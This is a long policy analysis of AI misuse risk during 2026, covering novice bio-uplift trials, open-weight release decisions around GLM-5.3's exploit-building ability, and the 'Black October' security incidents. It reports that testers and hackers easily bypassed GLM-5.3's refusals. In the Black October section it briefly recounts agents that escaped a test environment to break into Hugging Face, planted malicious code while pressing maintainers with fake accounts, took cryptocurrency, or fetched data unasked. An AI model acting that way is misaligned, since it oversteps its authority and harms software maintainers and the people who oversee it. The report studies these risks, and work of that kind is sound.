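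In the newest trial, Reflection AI compared two open models, Beam and Kimi K3. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, ten using only Beam and ten using only Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, a difference mostly due to one Kimi K3 user who scored 56.

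From this, Reflection AI concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it had no group without a model and so could not measure uplift. Reflection AI itself says the result is not statistically significant. The person who scored 56 is also hard to dismiss as an outlier, because someone worried about terrorism cares less about the typical novice than about the rare one who gets a long way. One in ten did so here in an afternoon, at least on paper.

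### Is laboratory skill the real obstacle?

Those who discount the test scores argue that a would-be attacker lacks hands-on skill and the right materials, which a chatbot can't supply. The Active Site result seems to support them. Almost all the participants failed, even with the best models of the time, a stocked laboratory and two months to work.

SecureBio's scientists think this argument lumps together very different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, from late October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with a supervisor or weeks without one, following a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which American universities teach to well over 100,000 biology graduates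 a year.

The trial partly supports them. Its organisers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it by watching someone else, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Most of the novices failed the two later core tasks.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 6 November 2026) reanalyses one of those tasks and suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which only required reading sequences. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) produced the correct result, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main problem. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces and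 then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes that misled the participants, and they handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift, but how much more is unclear. The 29 participants who made the right choices may have been the most able, and 17 of them still failed at the bench.

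The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) cites a demonstration that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. It also calls the evidence mixed on whether models improve people's performance in the laboratory. Accurate guidance removes one obstacle, but the user still has to do the laboratory work.

SecureBio built the VCT, helped to run the computer-based trial and worked on the reanalysis, so much of the evidence that the barrier is falling comes from one organisation. That is no reason to reject the evidence, but other groups should repeat the work. The trials also give neither side much evidence about how hard it is to get materials, because Active Site supplied everything. A real attacker would have to order DNA, equipment and cells without attracting attention.

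By late 2026, the evidence showed that people could easily get good advice from open models, but not that a novice could use that advice to make a weapon.

### Why developers kept publishing

A developer that would withhold a model only if danger had been demonstrated could still publish on this evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they had doubts, while Reflection AI took reassurance from a small, inconclusive trial. But if developers must prove a capable model safe, they may never be able to publish one. In February 2026 the machine learning researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Anthropic warned the same month that ruling out that a model has reached its next threshold, which covers helping state weapons programmes, "may soon be difficult or impossible". James Zhang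 (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes both and adds that governments have no clear procedure for restricting a release when evaluators raise an alarm.

Caution also required much less of Anthropic and OpenAI, which could go on selling their models behind classifiers, than of an open developer, which would have had to retrain its model or give up the release. If Greenblatt's estimate of the expected deaths is anywhere near right, either sacrifice would have been justified. But the developer bears the whole loss from holding back, while the deaths it might prevent are hypothetical and would fall on everyone.

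Good evidence arrives too slowly to affect most decisions. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced the models it tested. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the people who ran the trial, calls for a new trial about every six months because long studies do not fit commercial release schedules. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial proves they need them.

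Not testing for biological risk made it even easier for developers to keep releasing open weights, because they never had to explain why they published a model despite finding such risk.

Rules that compare a new model with existing ones removed much of the remaining pressure on developers that did test. Beam had the highest score of all 13 models on the pathogen test, about twice the experts' figure. GLM-5.2 had scored 60.7%, only 0.3 points lower, so Beam added almost nothing to what people could already download. Reflection AI therefore called Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability immaterial relative to other open models. OpenAI had seen a similarly small increase in capability with ChatGPT Agent, but considered it together with earlier increases. Reflection AI compared Beam with the latest open models, which already had the capability gained in those earlier increases.

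There was also no public scare to change anyone's mind. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic was able to find and block them because the conversations took place on its own service. Nobody can monitor conversations this way when a model runs on a private machine, so developers of open models would probably not know if people were using their models for similar work.

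## GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay before its weights were published

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to go on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to trusted organisations that defend important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to take it over or damage it. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to find flaws first. The defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws.

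Anthropic's decision set a reference level for hacking capability, as its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 had done for biology a year earlier. If danger were going to stop developers from publishing weights, it would probably do so at about this level. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it in August. Z.ai acknowledged the risk, held back the weights for two weeks and then published them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, measured how far ahead Mythos Preview was. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and awards points for each step towards taking control. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on this test, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 did better on a set of difficult capture-the-flag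 challenges, scoring 70.5% against Mythos Preview's 65.6%. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards that a developer would lose by releasing a model's weights.

### Three open models below that level

DeepSeek published V4-Pro around the time Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. On short hacking tasks, AISI found it about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older. It did worse than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full attempt with V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at advertised prices, against $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help only with steps the model can sometimes complete. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied when AISI persisted.

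Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model yet at hacking, about equal to Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Z.ai had published no hacking results of its own. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten exploit-building tests.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get round the refusals. A day later, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) argued that open models had closed the gap. By CAISI's figures this was premature, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score.

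Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In their tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

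On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given a way in. The simulated network has no defenders and sets off no alarms, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

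All three developers could have published these models even if they had set Mythos Preview as their limit, so the releases are weak evidence about whether any developer would stop there. They do show how quickly open models were approaching that limit. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. In October, *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks such models, gave a lag of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model.

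### The announcement of 14 August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August and said it would publish the weights in two weeks. The company built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 but trained it for longer on a wider range of practical tasks.

Reports differ on the model's size. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 700 billion parameters, while Hugging Face's *GLM-5* gives 744 billion for the February model that began the series. The files Z.ai later published contain 753 billion, the same number as GLM-5.2.

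Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports these hacking scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 36 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks | 216 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 70 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

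The last two columns show closed models. eWeek attributes the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, while Z.ai's card lists the model as Fable 5. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, and Z.ai adjusted its hours for how fast each model produces text, so they are not clock time.

Most headlines were about CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 came first. It led Fable 5 by 0.7 points, or about ten of the 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran the test once, so the difference could easily be chance. CyberGym is also less alarming than it sounds. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian IT company noze, explains that a model only has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw, not discover a new one, and that scores depend heavily on how much information the model gets about the flaw. When the test's creators varied this for an older model, its success rate ranged from 3.45% to 17.12%.

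An attacker would care more about the exploit tests, where GLM-5.3 scored well below the best closed models but far above every earlier open model in Z.ai's comparison. Z.ai's ExploitBench figures look trustworthy, since its score for Kimi K3 agrees with the governments' 32% and its score for GLM-5.2 is within three points of CAISI's. That puts GLM-5.3, at 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was probably weaker than Mythos Preview on a broader range of hacking skills. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months would put it level with the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview.

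The model card says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.ai had not meant the model's skill at building exploits to grow as much as it did. If training a model to find flaws also teaches it to exploit them, a developer will have trouble selling a flaw-finding model to defenders without also giving attackers the ability to build exploits.

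Z.ai presented the model mainly as a tool for defenders. On the day of the announcement, it opened a public register of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel. The oldest flaw dated from 1981, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis describes 1,097 flaws as medium to high severity, but Axios says more than 1,000 were high or critical.

People did much of this work alongside the models. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners. One security company had submitted 56% of the findings. By 18 August, noze counted 53 flaws that Z.ai had disclosed and 2,383 it was still keeping secret, so outsiders could check very few of them.

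### What Z.ai held back

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes a statement from Z.ai that the model's skills would help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks". Z.ai planned to release the model in stages. Selected security partners would test it in controlled settings, other users would get access through Z.ai's service, and the weights would follow once safety evaluations were complete.

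The first two stages overlapped. *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026) reported on 14 August that all subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 from that day. eWeek says Z.ai kept the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. So Z.ai was selling a version of the model to the public while it reviewed the weights.

That is a reasonable order if the safeguards on the service work. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored what the model did, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the model when somebody downloads it. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model after release.

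Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer before Z.ai had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. He took the delay as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Wagner was not wholly independent, because Concordia AI had written its risk management framework for open models with Z.ai. That framework calls for stricter thresholds for open models, but Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 names no level at which the company would have kept the weights private.

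### What others said before the weights came out

Rivals had two weeks to object. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the most prominent to comment. Shortly before, in July, OpenAI had a serious accident in which models that researchers were testing without safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Experts told Axios that open models would be able to do the same within months, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that removing an open model's safeguards was trivial (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

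On 17 August, Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that companies had been releasing open models whose hacking ability was only a few months behind the frontier. He wrote that the next one, apparently due at the end of August, "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name GLM-5.3, but according to DeepLearning.AI's article, he linked to the model's launch page.

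Brockman did not ask Z.ai to keep the weights private. Much of his post told other organisations how to defend themselves, largely by using AI agents to find and fix flaws in their own systems. He recommended OpenAI's products for this, though he acknowledged that competitors sold similar ones. Knight (2026) pointed out in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here* that OpenAI had a commercial interest in the advice. Still, it is striking that a leading developer thought the release would make attacks significantly worse and treated it as something to prepare for, without suggesting that anyone could prevent it.

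Others welcomed the model. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tested GLM-5.3 for finding bugs, and he expected its low price to make it very useful to defenders. This side's best example came from Hugging Face, where staff had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because safeguards kept American closed models from helping. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

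In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published before GLM-5.3 was announced, the AI safety researcher Henry Papadatos called Delangue's view overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, and he thought developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Hugging Face case shows that closed models' safeguards can hinder a defender during an emergency. But the model that helped was GLM-5.2, which was already public, so the case does not show that defenders also needed the weights of a much stronger model.

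DeepLearning.AI's article suggested that people might be more alarmed than the threat justified, because Kimi K3 had failed to run code of its choice using any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. That result was weak evidence that GLM-5.3 posed little threat, since GLM-5.3 had scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on the same test.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, was impressed by the model but doubted that the delay would accomplish much. He wrote that "this type of safety barely matters when true open-weights are coming", whether from Z.ai or another developer, because the least careful developer determines what everyone can get. He gave Z.ai credit for looking for flaws and getting them fixed, but thought the job was too big for one company and wanted governments or industry groups to lead preparations on a much larger scale.

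### What changed in two weeks

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, fourteen days after the announcement. Another Noze article, *GLM-5.3*, gives 25 August, which may be when Z.ai created the download page. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced hacking ability.

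On 14 August, 杨 reported that Z.ai planned to harden the model as well as evaluate it, limiting its ability to attack as far as possible while preserving its value to defenders. Successful hardening would probably have lowered GLM-5.3's scores on the exploit tests. But the model card published with the weights lists the same scores that Z.ai announced on 14 August, and it mentions no changes made during the review. The hardening may only have taught the model to refuse more requests, or Z.ai may have changed the model's abilities without repeating the tests. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) concluded that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved. Anthropic's researchers tested the published model in September and found its safeguards easy to bypass.

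The delay could also have given software makers time to repair the flaws in Z.ai's register. People who find a flaw normally keep it secret until the maker has a fix ready, so most of the 2,383 flaws still secret on 18 August were probably unrepaired. Ten days later, anyone could download the kind of model that had found them. Z.ai did offer to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which may have helped some maintainers more than the delay did.

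GLM-5.2 was released under the standard MIT licence. GLM-5.3's licence is almost identical, but it adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Before any commercial use, they must pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides what the review covers. The condition affects a few giant cloud companies, which already have large security teams. It does not apply to smaller hosting companies, and criminals would ignore it. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the standard MIT licence.

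The model's size restricts its use more than the licence does. Cornelißen reports that the full version takes up about 1,500 gigabytes and the most compressed version 217, but that this much compression markedly reduces quality. A computer costing roughly €10,000 can barely hold a moderately compressed version. He argues that anyone with that much hardware could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested. He also notes that no company can cut off someone who runs the model privately, which could easily be worth €10,000 to a serious criminal group. People had downloaded the main version more than 94,000 times by 2 September, according to noze.

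### A delay with a fixed end

The delay can arguably be seen as a weak form of the predicted stop. Z.ai changed its plans because of a dangerous ability, as forecasters expected developers to do. It also published hacking results and a warning, whereas it had released GLM-5.2 two months earlier without any hacking results. Waiting put Z.ai at a disadvantage. Lambert thinks it normally releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and that Chinese developers keep up partly by skipping that wait. Z.ai is also publicly traded, and he believes its scores on public tests directly affect its share price. A company that holds back weights for two weeks might hold them back for longer if a later model is more dangerous.

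Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the review had finished, and published the weights exactly on schedule. It did not say what result would have made it keep them private. The review therefore appears to have been preparation for release, however thorough it was. OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss in 2025 was closer to a real stop, because OpenAI set no new date and tested the model against a threshold that it could have failed.

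The forecast that developers would stop depended on four premises, two of which held for GLM-5.3. Z.ai detected the dangerous ability before release, and it accepted the evidence because it came from its own tests. Those two premises had looked doubtful in biology, where developers could point to inconclusive trials or had not tested at all. The forecast failed here because Z.ai believed it had an acceptable alternative to withholding the weights, which was to delay them briefly, add refusals and give defenders a small head start.

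Z.ai also could not have justified the release by pointing to other open models, as Reflection AI later did for Beam in biology. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 solved nearly three times as many ExploitGym tasks in two hours as Kimi K3. A rule that compared new models with existing open ones would have blocked the release unless it allowed very large increases in capability. GLM-5.3 would have passed a comparison with closed models, since companies already sold better ones, but those companies could block dangerous requests and ban users.

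The release is enough to refute the forecast that developers in general would stop publishing weights at about this level of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 was near the frontier. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 60 on its general index, while Claude Opus 5, the highest-scoring closed model listed in DeepLearning.AI's article, scored 63. Z.ai published the weights deliberately, and nothing in its published results suggests that it removed the dangerous abilities first. Developers could still stop at a higher level of hacking ability, or because of the risk of biological weapons. The leading American companies kept their most capable hacking models closed, but they did not usually publish their best weights anyway.

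The release of GLM-5.3 did not disprove the forecasts of a government ban. Lambert had expected the United States to block this kind of model by January 2027. Only Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, but that deadline had not yet passed. Scott Alexander had forecast a ban after a costly attack, and the release gave criminals a better tool for carrying one out.

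## What followed the release of GLM-5.3

Most people who expected developers to keep dangerous weights private thought that publishing them would do intolerable harm. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026 began to test that belief. Within nine weeks, researchers had used the model to build attacks on current versions of a major web browser. There was also so much bad security news in October that people gave the month a name, though there is little sign so far that GLM-5.3 caused it.

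### How dangerous testers found the model

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Their own study, for Anthropic, appeared on 29 September.

Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated GLM-5.3 almost as good as Mythos Preview at this. Their similar scores on ExploitBench are consistent with that rating.

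The two models differed far more in their safeguards. Using simple techniques in simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Even at the 64% rate, GLM-5.3's safeguards would barely slow down someone who can try again. If each attempt is independent, the chance of failing three times in a row is about 5% (0.36 cubed).

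Anthropic sells Claude, so this comparison served its interests. Part of the gap would exist however careful the developer was, because classifiers are not part of the weights that an open release distributes. Le Fil IA reported that by the end of September people were already sharing copies with the restrictions removed. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but added that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

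The security company Irregular also found a large advance. It ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Completing an attack once does not show that a model is reliable, and in separate tests GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would hinder criminals as well as legitimate users.

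Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores had shown a similar increase.

### Attacks on Firefox and Chrome

Epoch AI tested the model on browsers that people were using at the time, whereas most benchmarks use old flaws in software that nobody still runs in that form. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the patch gap, the time between a software maker publishing a repair in its code and users receiving the update. During that time, the repair gives anyone who understands it a clue to the weakness in the version users still have. Exploiting that clue used to take a lot of time and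 expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each version of Firefox, with only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Just visiting the attacker's web page would have exposed the files on a Firefox user's computer, including passwords saved in the browser. Firefox has about 200 million users.

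Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, not counting preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Few such hackers could pay for that much experimentation, but a well-funded criminal group could. Because Firefox now issues an update every week, the group would then pay roughly $1,000 a week to keep up. An attack that was ready within two days of an update could work for about five more days, until the next one.

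None of the companies that ran the model for Epoch AI, including Z.ai, stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. The result therefore shows a weakness in hosted services as well as a danger of open weights.

Epoch AI spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome, and all of them failed. Ament and colleagues take little comfort from this, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They named Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, as a candidate.

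The failure is hard to reconcile with Le Fil IA's report that GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of the model, built a reliable attack on Chrome in Anthropic's tests for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, less than half as many as the full model. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles and nobody reads them before publication, so the figure calls for some caution. Both results could still be right, because Anthropic may have given Flash a known flaw to work from, as ExploitBench does, or an older or less protected copy of the browser. Either would make the task much easier than attacking the current version of Chrome.

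The experiment also led to a security fix in Firefox. The attacks on the most recent versions depended on a second flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October, three days before Epoch AI published its results. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

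### Black October

The name "Black October" spread in the second half of the month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) traces it to the week before the article's publication on 30 October. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes a popular Reddit thread in which one user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in the history of cybersecurity. Others thought AI was only making old flaws easier to find, and that installing updates promptly and taking ordinary precautions would still be enough.

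The name covers very different events, some of which were newly disclosed flaws rather than attacks. The most important of these flaws were PHP2Shell, a roughly ten-year-old pair in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Lake (2026) recounts in *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* that researchers found them with the help of AI models. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said on 21 October that it had not seen anyone exploit them. On 26 October it added them to its list of flaws under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems.

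Epoch AI's experiment would lead one to expect this sequence, in which attackers strike after a fix is published but before it is installed. GLM-5.3 might have helped some of them, but hackers were exploiting newly published flaws long before AI could help, and these attackers also had access to other models.

Other incidents were break-ins. Attackers tampered with the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, so that its customers received malicious software. The Daily Dot says this went on between April and July 2026. Z.ai did not announce GLM-5.3 until August, so the attackers cannot have used it, although weaker open models were already available during the attack.

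Lake also describes a hacker who used ARTEX, an AI tool for testing whether systems can be broken into, from late September to early October, after GLM-5.3's release. The tool's name does not show which model it was running, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the hacker used GLM-5.3.

Several of the month's stories were about AI agents that took unauthorised actions, and the agents Lake describes all used closed models. During a test by the UK's AISI in July, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainers to accept it, but they refused. An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own, though the tokens were on a test network and had little real value. A Claude model working on a statistics project retrieved public vote counts from a Georgia state website without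 being asked. Lake attributes some of the month's other incidents to human error.

Neither Lake nor The Daily Dot connects the PHP, GitLab or AOMEI incidents to an open-weight model. This does less to rule out an open-weight model than it would a closed one, because no developer can see what people do with GLM-5.3 on private machines. Investigators might recover the attacker's tools or recognize patterns in the code that are typical of a particular model, but in many cases they will probably never learn which model the attacker used.

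Lambert and the Reddit thread both pointed to graphs that show the number of reported flaws rising steeply, but this doesn't settle the question either. As The Daily Dot notes, the rise would mean that people are finding and reporting more flaws, and successful attacks may not have risen at the same rate. If most of the people looking for flaws are defenders, the rise is partly good news.

On 29 October Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, halted withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions by hackers. Scott Alexander expected damage on that scale to provoke a panic and a ban on open weights if the criminals had used an open model. Lambert mentions the case but thinks cryptocurrency is a poor guide to what AI has changed, because thieves have been robbing such companies for years.

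### What people had predicted

The alarming forecasts date from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Lambert collected three of them. On 7 April Anthropic warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said the model would give attackers unknown flaws in "essentially all the software on Earth" and that "it would be chaos". On 10 April Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got hold of it, "it would be an actual disaster".

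At the end of that month, Chmura (2026) made a more modest forecast in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. She expected people to exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months, because AI would shorten the time between finding a flaw and attacking it. The PHP attacks fit this well, though one example cannot establish an increase. Her forecast also concerned AI hacking in general, so it could turn out to be right even if open weights made no difference.

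A few weeks before Black October got its name, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos Preview, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. Even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, he wrote, "the world would have been more or less fine". He expected that security incidents would have clearly risen, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden leap in danger. In his view, the people warning about open models had made a prediction that could be proved false, and were "set up to be wrong".

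The best argument for this view is that a working exploit is only one part of a crime. Lambert makes this point about Epoch AI's Firefox attack, which would have required the hacker to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. A thief would then still have to turn stolen files into money without being caught. Making one step much easier doesn't make the whole crime easier by the same amount. Defenders also respond. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response teams were under strain in October, and Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working.

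Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* gives a reason to doubt that the other steps will hold criminals back. It describes an underground economy in which specialists already sell access to victims' networks, handle payments and trade in hacking tools. Saxe argues that most of that economy doesn't need help with any single task, but that an AI agent that runs privately and helps a little with many tasks could transform it by letting one person direct several break-ins at once. Saxe wrote this about GLM-5.2, which was much worse at building exploits than GLM-5.3. On this account, the harm from open models would mostly be more crime of familiar kinds, and it would be a mistake to look for a single spectacular failure.

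A larger gap in Lambert's argument about an open Mythos Preview is that defenders had nearly five months to prepare between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Those in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws first. If Anthropic had published its weights in April, attackers would have started looking the same day. A quiet September therefore can't show that keeping Mythos Preview closed was unnecessary, because keeping it closed may be why September was quiet.

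Much remained unfixed despite that head start. The two PHP flaws, about a decade old, were still there in September, when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for them. CISA had seen no attacks on them by 21 October, almost eight weeks after the release. Attackers may not have searched very hard with the model, or it may not have been able to find flaws like these. Either explanation gives some support to Lambert, who doubted that a dangerous ability would quickly lead to widespread damage.

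On 30 October, after the run of disclosures, he wrote that he still largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and noted that he was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for what was coming, which he now described as an expensive, forced change in how companies work with software. He thought the word still worked for readers who already expected AI to bring difficulties, but said it understated the trouble for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had talked about instability without forecasting catastrophe, and called Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the other two. He thought the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

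Some of Lambert's critics had replied that AI safety researchers never predicted a true disaster. He answered that what matters is how people hear a warning. That is a fair complaint about public debate but a poor way to score a forecast. Wiblin did use the word "disaster", and nothing traced to GLM-5.3 by the end of October was one. Anthropic wrote only that the consequences could be severe, and a couple of months without a catastrophe cannot refute that. Lambert expected a clear rise in attacks from an open Mythos Preview, so part of the dispute is about how large a rise people should accept. A hospital that loses its records would probably answer differently from a software company with a large security team.

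### What defenders gained

When it launched GLM-5.3, Z.ai argued that strong tools for cyber defence should be available to open-source developers and small security teams. Baptista and Chen describe this as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A volunteer who maintains important software may not qualify or have time to apply, but can use GLM-5.3 through any company that hosts it.

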